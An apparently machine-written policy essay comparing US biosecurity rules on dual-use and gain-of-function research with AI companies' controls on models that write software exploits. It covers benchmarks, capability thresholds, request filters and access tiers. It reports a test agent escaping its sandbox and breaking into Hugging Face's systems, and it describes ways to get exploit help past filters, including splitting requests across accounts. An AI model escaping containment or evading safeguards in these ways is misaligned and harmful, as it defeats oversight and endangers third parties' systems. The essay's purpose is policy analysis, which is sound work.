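# Lessons from life-science publication controls for AI-written software exploits

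## Dangerous findings in biology and in software

Dual-use research has good aims but produces results that others could use to cause harm. A study of how a flu virus adapts to a new host can show health agencies which strains to watch, but it can also give ideas to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Biologists, journal editors and governments have argued for two decades over which of this research to fund, review, publish or withhold. AI companies now face a similar choice, because their models find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. One large difference is that a software maker can often ship a fix within days, while nobody can make a population immune to a new pathogen that fast.

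Taken literally, the definition of dual use covers almost everything. Sam Weiss Evans accepts this in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. US officials had settled on a smaller category, "dual use research of concern", limited to pathogens and to knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". Evans's counterexample is a drug company whose researchers had built AI models to predict toxicity so that they could avoid it. For a security conference, they used the models to search for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours they had 40,000 that were likely lethal, including the nerve agent VX. No list of dangerous pathogens would have caught that work. The narrow category is still practical, because reviewers can apply it and nobody can review all of science.

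Gain-of-function research means experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Much of it is ordinary laboratory work, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. Policy concerns the experiments that make an agent more dangerous. In the best-known case, from the early 2010s, researchers identified mutations that could let highly pathogenic bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall recalled this case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025).

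A virus like that poses two risks. Someone could steal it, or make it from the published recipe, and release it on purpose. Protection against such misuse is called biosecurity. A technician could also catch it through a torn glove and carry it home, and protection against such accidents is called biosafety. The two risks need different controls, because withholding a paper doesn't prevent lab accidents and better air filters don't stop a malicious reader from using the recipe.

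AI companies have both problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies two main ways hacking ability could lead to harm. A malicious user could develop attacks with the model, or the model itself could take a harmful action that nobody authorised. The second has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on exploit writing, with production safeguards off and limited internet access. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that an agent got out through an unknown flaw in network software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was much closer to a laboratory leak than to bioterrorism. Publication controls, which are a biosecurity tool, would not have prevented it.

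### One flaw, from discovery to fix

In an invented example, thousands of programs use the same free code library to open image files. The library reserves memory according to the width written at the top of each file, but never checks that number against the data that follows. A file with a false width therefore makes the program write past the end of the reserved memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and it has been in the code for six years.

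On 1 March a researcher who has been feeding the library millions of malformed images sees it crash. The library's maintainers do not know about the flaw, which makes it a zero-day. The term also covers flaws that maintainers know about but have not yet fixed. The crash alone does not give anyone control of a machine. The researcher spends another week rearranging the bytes of the image until the program runs a command hidden in the file instead of crashing. The image is now an exploit, and anyone who can get a victim to open it can run commands on the victim's machine.

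The researcher writes privately to the maintainers, attaches the crashing image, and promises to publish nothing until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. On 2 April the maintainers release a patch that fixes the flaw. From then on the flaw is an N-day, meaning that a patch exists but every machine that has not installed it is still vulnerable. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, notice that the maintainers added a check on the width, and work back to the flaw.

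Phones that update themselves have the fix by 4 April. A company that tests updates and installs them monthly has it on 30 April. A hospital scanner whose manufacturer built the library into its software in 2019 may never get it. The patch gap is the time between 2 April and the day a system gets the fix, and the exploit stays useful to an attacker until then.

A virologist who finds a dangerous mutation has no equivalent of a software maintainer to report it to. Health agencies can watch for the mutation and companies can start work on a vaccine, but neither response is equivalent to what happened on 4 April.

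### Findings, artefacts and producers

Somebody could try to keep three things in this story from an attacker. The first is the finding that the library does not check the width. The second is the artefact, the crafted image, which works even for someone who does not understand the flaw. The third is the producer, the researcher who found this flaw and can find another. In biology, the finding is the knowledge that certain mutations let a virus spread through the air, the artefact is the gene sequence or the virus sample itself, and the producer is the laboratory.

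A software exploit is closer to use than a biological design. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a study of AI in the life sciences, told the National Academies workshop that biological designs on a computer are only hypotheses, and become a worry when someone transfers them into the physical world. That transfer takes a laboratory, skill and repeated experiments, whereas an exploit can be used as written and copied for free.

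Biology's publication rules apply to findings and artefacts. An editor or review board receives a manuscript after the work is finished and decides whether to publish all of it, some of it or none. Biology also has separate controls on producers, such as funding conditions and laboratory inspections, which apply earlier.

An AI model writes an exploit when a user asks for it, so there is no manuscript for a reviewer to see first. Keeping one exploit secret achieves little if the next user can ask for it again. The same was true of the drug company's toxic molecules. Its researchers could lock away the list of 40,000, but anyone with a copy of the models could generate a very similar list in six hours of computing. Biologists at the workshop were already worried about this. Stuart raised the idea of releasing a biological model while withholding some of the data behind it, but noted that this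 would make the model less useful for developing countermeasures and that a determined attacker could retrain it on other data.

AI companies mostly control who may ask and what the model will answer. OpenAI sells its security models through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes its two tiers: Blue, for general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Red, for models trained specially for security research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the Red-tier model GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of a set of requests for advanced security work, including building exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built it, responded to 1.5%, and the version for Blue-tier defenders responded to 2%. These rates count answers whether or not they worked, so they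 measure what OpenAI permits far more than what the underlying model could do.

Anthropic offers one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use the Fable version, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The three categories overlap. A patch reveals most of a finding even if no one writes a paper. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is a producer distributed as a file. After its release, its maker can no longer decide which questions it answers.

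### What current models can do

In March 2026, AI's ability to write software exploits was limited but worth watching. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Given hundreds of chances at dozens of bugs, the model succeeded in two cases. The exploit the paper describes worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of a modern browser's protections.

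Models were already scoring near the top of several older tests, so researchers needed better ones to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the confusion that year about how far Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to these bunched scores. Two tests published in May 2026 showed clear gaps between the models again.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the work of four universities and institutes with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, covers the step that the researcher worked on during the week in March, turning a crash into a working exploit. It contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, the AI agent receives the source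 code, an input that triggers the flaw and a short description, but by default not the patch. The agent must make the target run code with privileges it should not have, and prove it by fetching a secret string that it could not otherwise reach. A second AI agent then reviews the attempt and rejects it if the exploit used an easier flaw than the intended one.

With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit per flaw, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

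OpenAI has since published higher figures, which appear in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

| Model | ExploitGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
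| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Neowin |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Bot Mutiny |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Bot Mutiny |

These scores should not be read as a trend. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 is almost double the one in the original paper, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below its predecessor. The most likely explanation is that the test settings (time limits, surrounding tools, which defences were on) changed between publications. The most reliable comparison is from a single OpenAI announcement in November, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%.

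*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts later in the life of a flaw, when the patch is out (2 April in the invented case). For each of 41 flaws in V8, it gives the agent the patch and leaves every normal protection on. Progress is scored in 16 steps. The lowest steps only require the agent to reach the faulty code and make it crash. Higher steps require it to read and write memory inside the walled-off area where V8 keeps its data, then outside that area. At the top step, it runs code of its own choosing. The grading is hard to cheat. For instance, to test whether an exploit can read forbidden memory, the grader hides a new random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. Google offers $10,000 for each of these flaws to the first person who submits a working exploit.

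In May, Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Among the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw. A few months later GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and noze reports that OpenAI had by then rebuilt the test using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the original test supplies the known flaw, the patch, the vulnerable and fixed programs, and debugging tools. OpenAI also ran it without production safeguards, and some of the older flaws may have public write-ups that the model saw in training. The 39.0% score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw that nobody has yet explained in public.

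Neither benchmark measures discovery, since the agent always starts from a known flaw, so the evidence on discovery comes from other tests. OpenAI gave Astra a hardened operating system to attack. The model found several unknown vulnerabilities and within 12 hours had built a working exploit from one of them, which gave an ordinary user higher privileges. Irregular, an outside security company, set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

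Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction. Astra is nevertheless generally available, with refusals and monitoring as safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of GPT-6, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research set-up. It also found 81 previously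 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls their overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any model the company had released by September. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model was even better at finding vulnerabilities.

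The Firefox result also shows why companies do not simply remove the skill through training. Exploit writing is dual-use, because defenders do it too. As Wang and colleagues note, a working exploit shows whether a flaw is serious, which patch should come first and whether a defence holds.

### The life-science record in dates

American science started from a presumption of openness. During the Cold War a National Academies committee weighed whether to restrict physics research that might help Soviet missile builders, and concluded in 1982 that openly demonstrated achievement gave better security than secrecy. A presidential directive of 1985 then exempted fundamental research from security oversight unless the government classified it. The anthrax letters of 2001 reopened the question for biology, and these are the main events since:

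- 2003: Journal editors issue a joint statement on scientific publication and security.
- 2004: The Fink report, named after its committee's chair, identifies seven activities of concern and leads to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.
- 2011–12: Scientists and officials dispute whether journals should print two papers on H5N1 bird flu in full.
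- 2014–17: The US government pauses funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- 2024: A US policy issued in May covers both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential; the government later rescinds it.
- 2026: A new US policy in July creates a single independent third-party review body.

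## How each field decides what is too dangerous

American biologists first classified dangerous research by type of experiment. The Fink report of 2004 identified seven types that experts should discuss before anyone ran them or published them in full. These experiments would make a vaccine useless, give a pathogen resistance to drugs, make a microbe more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, hide it from diagnostic tests, or make it easier to turn into a weapon. The committee tied none of the seven to a particular pathogen, so a reviewer had to consider what the experiment would do, whatever organism it used.

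Eight years later the government added a list of organisms. The U.S. Government's 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern applied to 15 agents and toxins, among them anthrax, Ebola, plague, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. Officials had to review a federally funded project if it used one of the 15 and they could reasonably expect it to do one of these things:

- make the agent's effects more harmful
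- disrupt immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- make it resistant to useful drugs, or harder to detect
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- change which species or tissues it infects
- make a host population more susceptible to it
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent

A project that met both conditions still had to fit the general definition of dual-use research of concern, including its "directly misapplied" test. If it did, the funder and the researchers worked out a plan to reduce the risk, for instance by redesigning the experiment or tightening laboratory security. Officials would consider redaction, classification or withdrawing funding only if milder measures were not enough.

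A scientist can check a list of 15 names in a minute, and two scientists will get the same answer. But a list's value depends on how well its authors guess the next threat. The 2012 list included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed hundreds of people nine years earlier, so the policy would not have covered an experiment that made a bat coronavirus spread between people.

Guidance issued in 2017 defined dangerous pathogens by their traits instead of by name. It covered experiments likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that would both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. But a description can fit the next threat as badly as a list can. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, yet it did enormous damage because it is so contagious. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers proposed widening reviews beyond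 pathogens with a high fatality rate.

The May 2024 policy used both methods. One category kept a list of experimental outcomes and a list of agents, which was longer than the 2012 one. The other covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, regardless of which organism the researchers started from. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules for a decade, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance. In a newspaper essay summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, other supporters criticised the policy for applying only to federally funded work and said the government still needed rules for computational tools such as AI.

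### Seven outcomes and no list

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) keeps the seven outcomes from 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of organisms. It calls the prohibited category "dangerous gain-of-function research". In 2012, the government used the seven outcomes to select projects for a closer look, but they now help define what it will not fund at all. Much of the criticism comes from using wording that was good enough for a first screening to set the limits of a ban.

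Without a list, the policy starts from a very broad definition of a biological agent. It covers any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, which includes bread mould. Almost all the narrowing comes from a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The policy defines such a consequence as an event with a substantially negative outcome for a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. This is nearly circular, but the examples are more useful: a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous once it spreads, so a published method can count as well as a leaked virus. The definition sets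 no minimum death toll or dollar loss, and it attaches no probability to the word "could". Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against the harm.

An invented flu laboratory shows how the tiers work. In each case, assume that the consequences could be serious enough to count.

- **Prohibited.** The laboratory grows a pandemic strain alongside an antiviral drug in order to breed resistance. It is seeking one of the seven outcomes, so it cannot have federal money. The ban also covers work that achieves such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of doing so.
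- **Potential.** The laboratory swaps a surface gene between two strains to study immunity, and colleagues see some chance that the hybrid will spread better. An agency may fund this only after a new independent review body has checked that it does not meet the prohibited definition.
- **Out of scope.** The laboratory tests a vaccine on infected ferrets. The virus could mutate into something worse, but experts would call that highly unlikely.

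The phrase "non-trivial likelihood" separates the ferret case from the hybrid case. Research has the potential for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count.

The wording is imprecise. "Non-trivial likelihood" defines "has the potential", but the definition of the middle tier instead uses "could potentially result in". The ban starts at "substantial risk", which has no definition. A reader can guess that substantial means more than non-trivial, but not how much more. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between the two tiers "ambiguous as written" and pointed out that the penalty for violations is high.

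### Whether the vagueness matters

The best argument for an outcome test is that it can cover things nobody has made yet, such as mirror organisms. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. A list of known pathogens can't include them, but the 2026 policy counts creating one as an enhancement of harmful consequences. Some scientists think it is too early for a ban, but the policy at least makes the ban clear.

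Defenders of the U.S. policy on high-risk life-science research also like its firmness. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and one of the fiercest critics of such work, had told Reason (2025) that the executive order behind the policy was a "major step".

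Lipsitch was less happy than he had been in 2024. Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Lipsitch thought the possible ways of implementing the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". That is a more damaging complaint than saying the rule is too strict, because it means a strong supporter of regulation could not tell from the text what the government had regulated. Biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall believed the policy was meant to chill all infectious disease research.

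虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in Science, gives some evidence of how officials apply this kind of wording. It describes 40 projects that the US National Institutes of Health paused in 2025 under the executive order, whose language the policy largely repeats. About half involved tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually expect to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen.

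If the list is read literally, a tuberculosis study that breeds drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises produces one of the seven outcomes. Only the societal-consequences condition could exclude such a study, and that condition has no numerical threshold. The pauses came before the new review body existed, so they may overstate how strict the finished system will be. Still, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health relayed experts' warnings in May 2025 that the order's wording was vague and broad enough to stop low-risk studies, and the government kept most of that wording.

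Gronvall's other objection is harder to fix with better drafting. She argued that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict what those experiments will produce. An outcome test applied in advance therefore depends on someone's forecast.

### The computational exemption

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent or modify a real one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of government agencies will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

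The policy's exemption for purely computational work transfers less well to software exploits than any of its other definitions. It makes sense in biology because the government can still regulate the laboratory work that turns a design into an organism. Developing an exploit is purely computational from the first crash to the finished attack, so an AI company that copied the exemption would exempt everything.

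### A threshold for the whole model

OpenAI's main line applies to what a model is able to do, before anyone considers a particular request. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels for cybersecurity. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

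- The model can find zero-days of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capabilities in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

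The perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence for this. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in through a different one it recalled from its training. Tests on real targets were stronger evidence. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas, and Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and after 29 hours had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that the build they were testing lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it did so in another 12 hours.

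"Many", "hardened" and "critical" are no more exact than "significant negative societal consequences". OpenAI's staff had to decide whether success against one browser and one operating system, together with the outside tests, counted as "many" systems. Irregular, the outside tester, had seen no success against fully hardened targets. Calling Astra Critical was still reasonable, because if the rating was wrong, OpenAI lost some time and annoyed some customers, while rating it too low could have given a powerful attack tool to anyone with an account.

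The rating also has a milder effect than its name suggests. It requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release but does not ban the model, so it resembles the risk-reduction plans of 2012 far more than the funding ban of 2026. A vague threshold does less damage when crossing it leads to precautions rather than a ban.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also ties safeguards to what a model can do. The versions in force in 2024 and 2025 set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automating AI research. They set none for cyber operations, which they treated as a capability to investigate. In practice, Anthropic still limits help with hacking by putting Fable's safeguards on one version of its model and making organisations apply for the other.

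A model's capability rating is a poor guide to what customers can get from it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model, is rated High and answers almost all advanced requests. Astra has the higher rating of Critical, but by default it refuses nearly all requests to write an exploit. The difference comes from the rules for individual requests.

### A filter on each request

OpenAI uses several safeguards to block dangerous answers. It trains the model to refuse some tasks. While the model writes, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns hacking or biology. If it does, a slower model compares the draft answer with a list of threat categories and blocks anything in the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that look suspicious.

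OpenAI blocks users outside its vetted-access programme from running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and from developing exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack. The restrictions are defined by a list of activities, much like the seven listed in the Fink report.

The advanced requests in OpenAI's August 2026 test also covered bypassing login checks and giving an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier completed 95.0%.

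Those figures make Blue look almost pointless. Tests of more ordinary security work, which OpenAI published in September, give a different impression:

| Type of request | Model | Completed by default | Completed under Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attack (red-teaming) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
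| Simulated attack (red-teaming) | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Under Blue, both models also completed all the tasks for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Blue therefore greatly improves a defender's ability to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but it hardly changes whether the model will help with the most dangerous work, because it removes the outer filters and leaves the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts cookies stored by Chrome. Sol refused it with and without the filters, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

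Defenders have complained about refusals, but the public evidence is thin and comes mostly through OpenAI. The company acknowledges that its general filters can block legitimate defensive work, and reports that security researchers met "persistent refusals" even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model for people it had already approved. That model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that fewer unnecessary refusals from its successor helped authorised researchers "preserve momentum". OpenAI published his remark in a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

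OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they could interrupt work unrelated to security, and that a wrongly flagged task would stop for customers using OpenAI's programming interface. These are false positives, as the tuberculosis projects were. But while a paused laboratory may lose a year, a blocked programmer can rephrase the request, apply for Blue or do the work by hand that afternoon.

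Filters also let through requests they should stop. Astra refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's test set, up from 59% for Sol. The outer filters might have caught some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI's own testers found further tricks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added defences against them. A patient attacker may not need a trick, because they can request harmless-looking pieces on different days from different accounts and assemble the attack themselves. OpenAI includes this in its threat model and has given its monitors more context across conversations for high-risk users, but a rule that judges one request at a time will always be weak against it.

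### "Write a proof of concept for this bug"

A proof of concept is code, or a file, that shows a flaw is real. In the invented case of the image library, security people would use the term for both the picture that crashed the program on 1 March and the picture that ran a hidden command a week later.

Suppose first that the rule is a list of protected targets, as in the 2012 biology policy. It would probably name the main browsers, phone and computer operating systems, and industrial control systems. It would not name a little-known library for opening images, so the model would write the exploit, even if thousands of programs and a hospital scanner contained that library. The biology list had the same kind of gap because it left out the coronavirus. The problem is worse in software because important products are built from obscure parts and nobody has a complete inventory of them.

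If the 2026 test listed "runs commands without the owner's permission" as an outcome, its likelihood question would be almost useless. A biologist may not know what an experiment will produce, but anyone who asks for a working exploit "seeks" the listed outcome. The decision would then depend on the societal consequences, and the model lacks most of the facts needed to judge them. It may not have information on whether a patch exists or how many machines still lack it. It may also be unable to tell whether the person asking maintains the library or wants to attack a hospital, because either could send the same eight-word request.

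OpenAI's rule combines a list of activities with a check on the user. Astra completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept requests by default and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's rule is the better one to borrow for requests, because an automated filter has to decide in seconds and treat similar requests alike, and it can recognise an activity from the text much more reliably than it can forecast the harm. The list should separate a file that only crashes a program from one that takes control of it, since a maintainer often needs only the crash to start on a fix.

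The outcome test works better for judging a whole model, because the company has weeks to test it on real targets with expert testers and can observe what it does instead of guessing. OpenAI's Critical threshold is already a test of this kind. It would be more useful if OpenAI stated how many systems count as "many", just as the biology policy would be clearer with a number for "substantial risk".

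Any list of dangerous activities will go out of date as attackers change their methods. This was a serious weakness in biology, where federal policy was still based on the 15 agents listed in 2012 when Covid arrived. An AI company can revise its list at any time. The share of advanced requests that OpenAI's specialist models completed rose from 57.3% to 95.0% from one model to the next, and OpenAI could tighten the rules just as quickly.

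## Review boards and what they can decide in time

Under the US policy of July 2026, five parties look at a risky biology proposal before federal money reaches the laboratory: the researcher, a committee at the researcher's institution, an official there who certifies the application, the funding agency and a single national review body. The invented flu laboratory would have to go through all five before making its hybrid virus.

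### From the researcher's desk to the review body

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research or falls into the "potential" tier. The hybrid is in the potential tier, so the researcher cannot submit the proposal yet.
2. The university's institutional review entity makes a first analysis of risks and benefits with the researcher. This committee needs at least five members who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it.
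3. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.
4. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer for itself. If it is considering the proposal, it asks the university for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
5. The independent third-party review body studies these papers and sends the agency a recommendation. The U.S. Government policy sets a target of 90 days from the day the body receives them.

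The plan in step 4 has to change the experiment so that the laboratory never makes a dangerous virus, rather than just add precautions for making one. For instance, the laboratory could put the new gene into a weakened strain.

The agency keeps the final decision, according to CITI Program, which provides compliance training for research institutions. But a negative recommendation would be hard to ignore, because the review body's job is to confirm that the work falls outside the ban. An agency that funded the hybrid against its advice would have to argue that the experts had misread the definition.

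The 90-day target applies only to the last stage, and only "to the extent practicable". Neither the university's committee nor the agency has a deadline for its stage, so the flu laboratory could easily wait half a year. Agency heads can request a 30-day review if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. A general study of flu immunity would probably not qualify.

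Most proposals should not get this far, because the researcher will answer "no" in step 1. The agency checks that answer if it is considering the proposal, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of "no" answers each year. There is no minimum, so the review body could comply without auditing any. Even at 25%, about three in four wrong answers would go unaudited. The penalty probably deters more people than the audit does, because a researcher who deliberately answers falsely can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

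Once the work has funding, the university's committee reviews it at least once a year. If the hybrid might meet the definition of dangerous research after all, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. The five-year penalty also applies to researchers who fail to recognise such a result, which is harsh when the result was unexpected.

### A deadline in October

The policy gave federal agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. It is not clear whether they did. The government had already missed its 2025 deadlines for the policy itself, as Reason reported. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept the agency's paused projects paused until it had set its own requirements. NIH's position was the same on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in early September.

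Agencies had until 17 November to give institutions detailed guidance, and the institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Some institutions may not know whether they need a committee. CITI Program points out that one passage requires a committee only where research might fall into the potential tier, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding.

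The policy continues the 2025 suspension until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so a delay in setting up the review body does not let dangerous work through. The 40 paused NIH projects, including the tuberculosis work, must wait for the body to be set up and then for its decision.

### What earlier boards did

American universities have biosafety committees under guidelines that NIH first issued nearly 50 years ago, when scientists were learning to move genes between organisms. The committees still mainly review work with modified or synthetic genetic material, checking such things as containment, laboratory practice and staff training. Many also review work with natural pathogens, though the NIH guidelines do not require it. NIH (2026) proposed in August to extend the rules to natural agents that cause human disease, and to toxins and prions. Since June 2025, the committees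 have had to post their minutes online.

Review entities for dual-use research are newer. NIH required institutions that worked with any of the 15 listed agents and toxins to have one by September 2015. An institution could appoint the same people to both committees.

At national level, NSABB reviewed very little. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that the government had asked it to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade:

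| Manuscripts | Received | NSABB's first advice |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the 1918 pandemic flu virus | 2005 | Publish, with more on the public health benefits |
| One on smallpox genomes | 2005 | Publish, with added context |
| One on an anthrax vaccine | 2011 | Fix scientific weaknesses, which would probably remove the concern |
| Two on H5N1 bird flu | 2011 | Publish without the details needed to repeat the work |

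The board reviewed six papers in a decade, and journals eventually published all of them. Harris took the small number as evidence that manuscripts with serious risks are rare, and expected them to stay rare. But the number may also be small because some dangerous papers were never referred. The board could review only papers that someone else had recognised as dangerous, and journal editors were in the best position to recognise them.

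A 2011 survey, which Harris cited, suggests that many editors were not ready for that job. Of the 127 editors surveyed, who served 292 life-science journals, only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and only 11 said their journal had a written policy on dual-use research. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, although nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity. Editors may well have become more alert since the H5N1 dispute, which began that year. Even so, the survey makes it hard to treat NSABB's six cases as a count of all the dangerous papers.

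Editors can reject a paper, which NSABB cannot do. By 2016, Harris knew of two manuscripts that editors had rejected because they and the authors could not agree about removing sensitive information. One described how to make smallpox evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere.

Under the 2017 guidance, the federal committee for enhanced pathogens at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, reviewed projects before they received funding. *High Risk Research* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that NIH had referred four projects to the committee by July 2025. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

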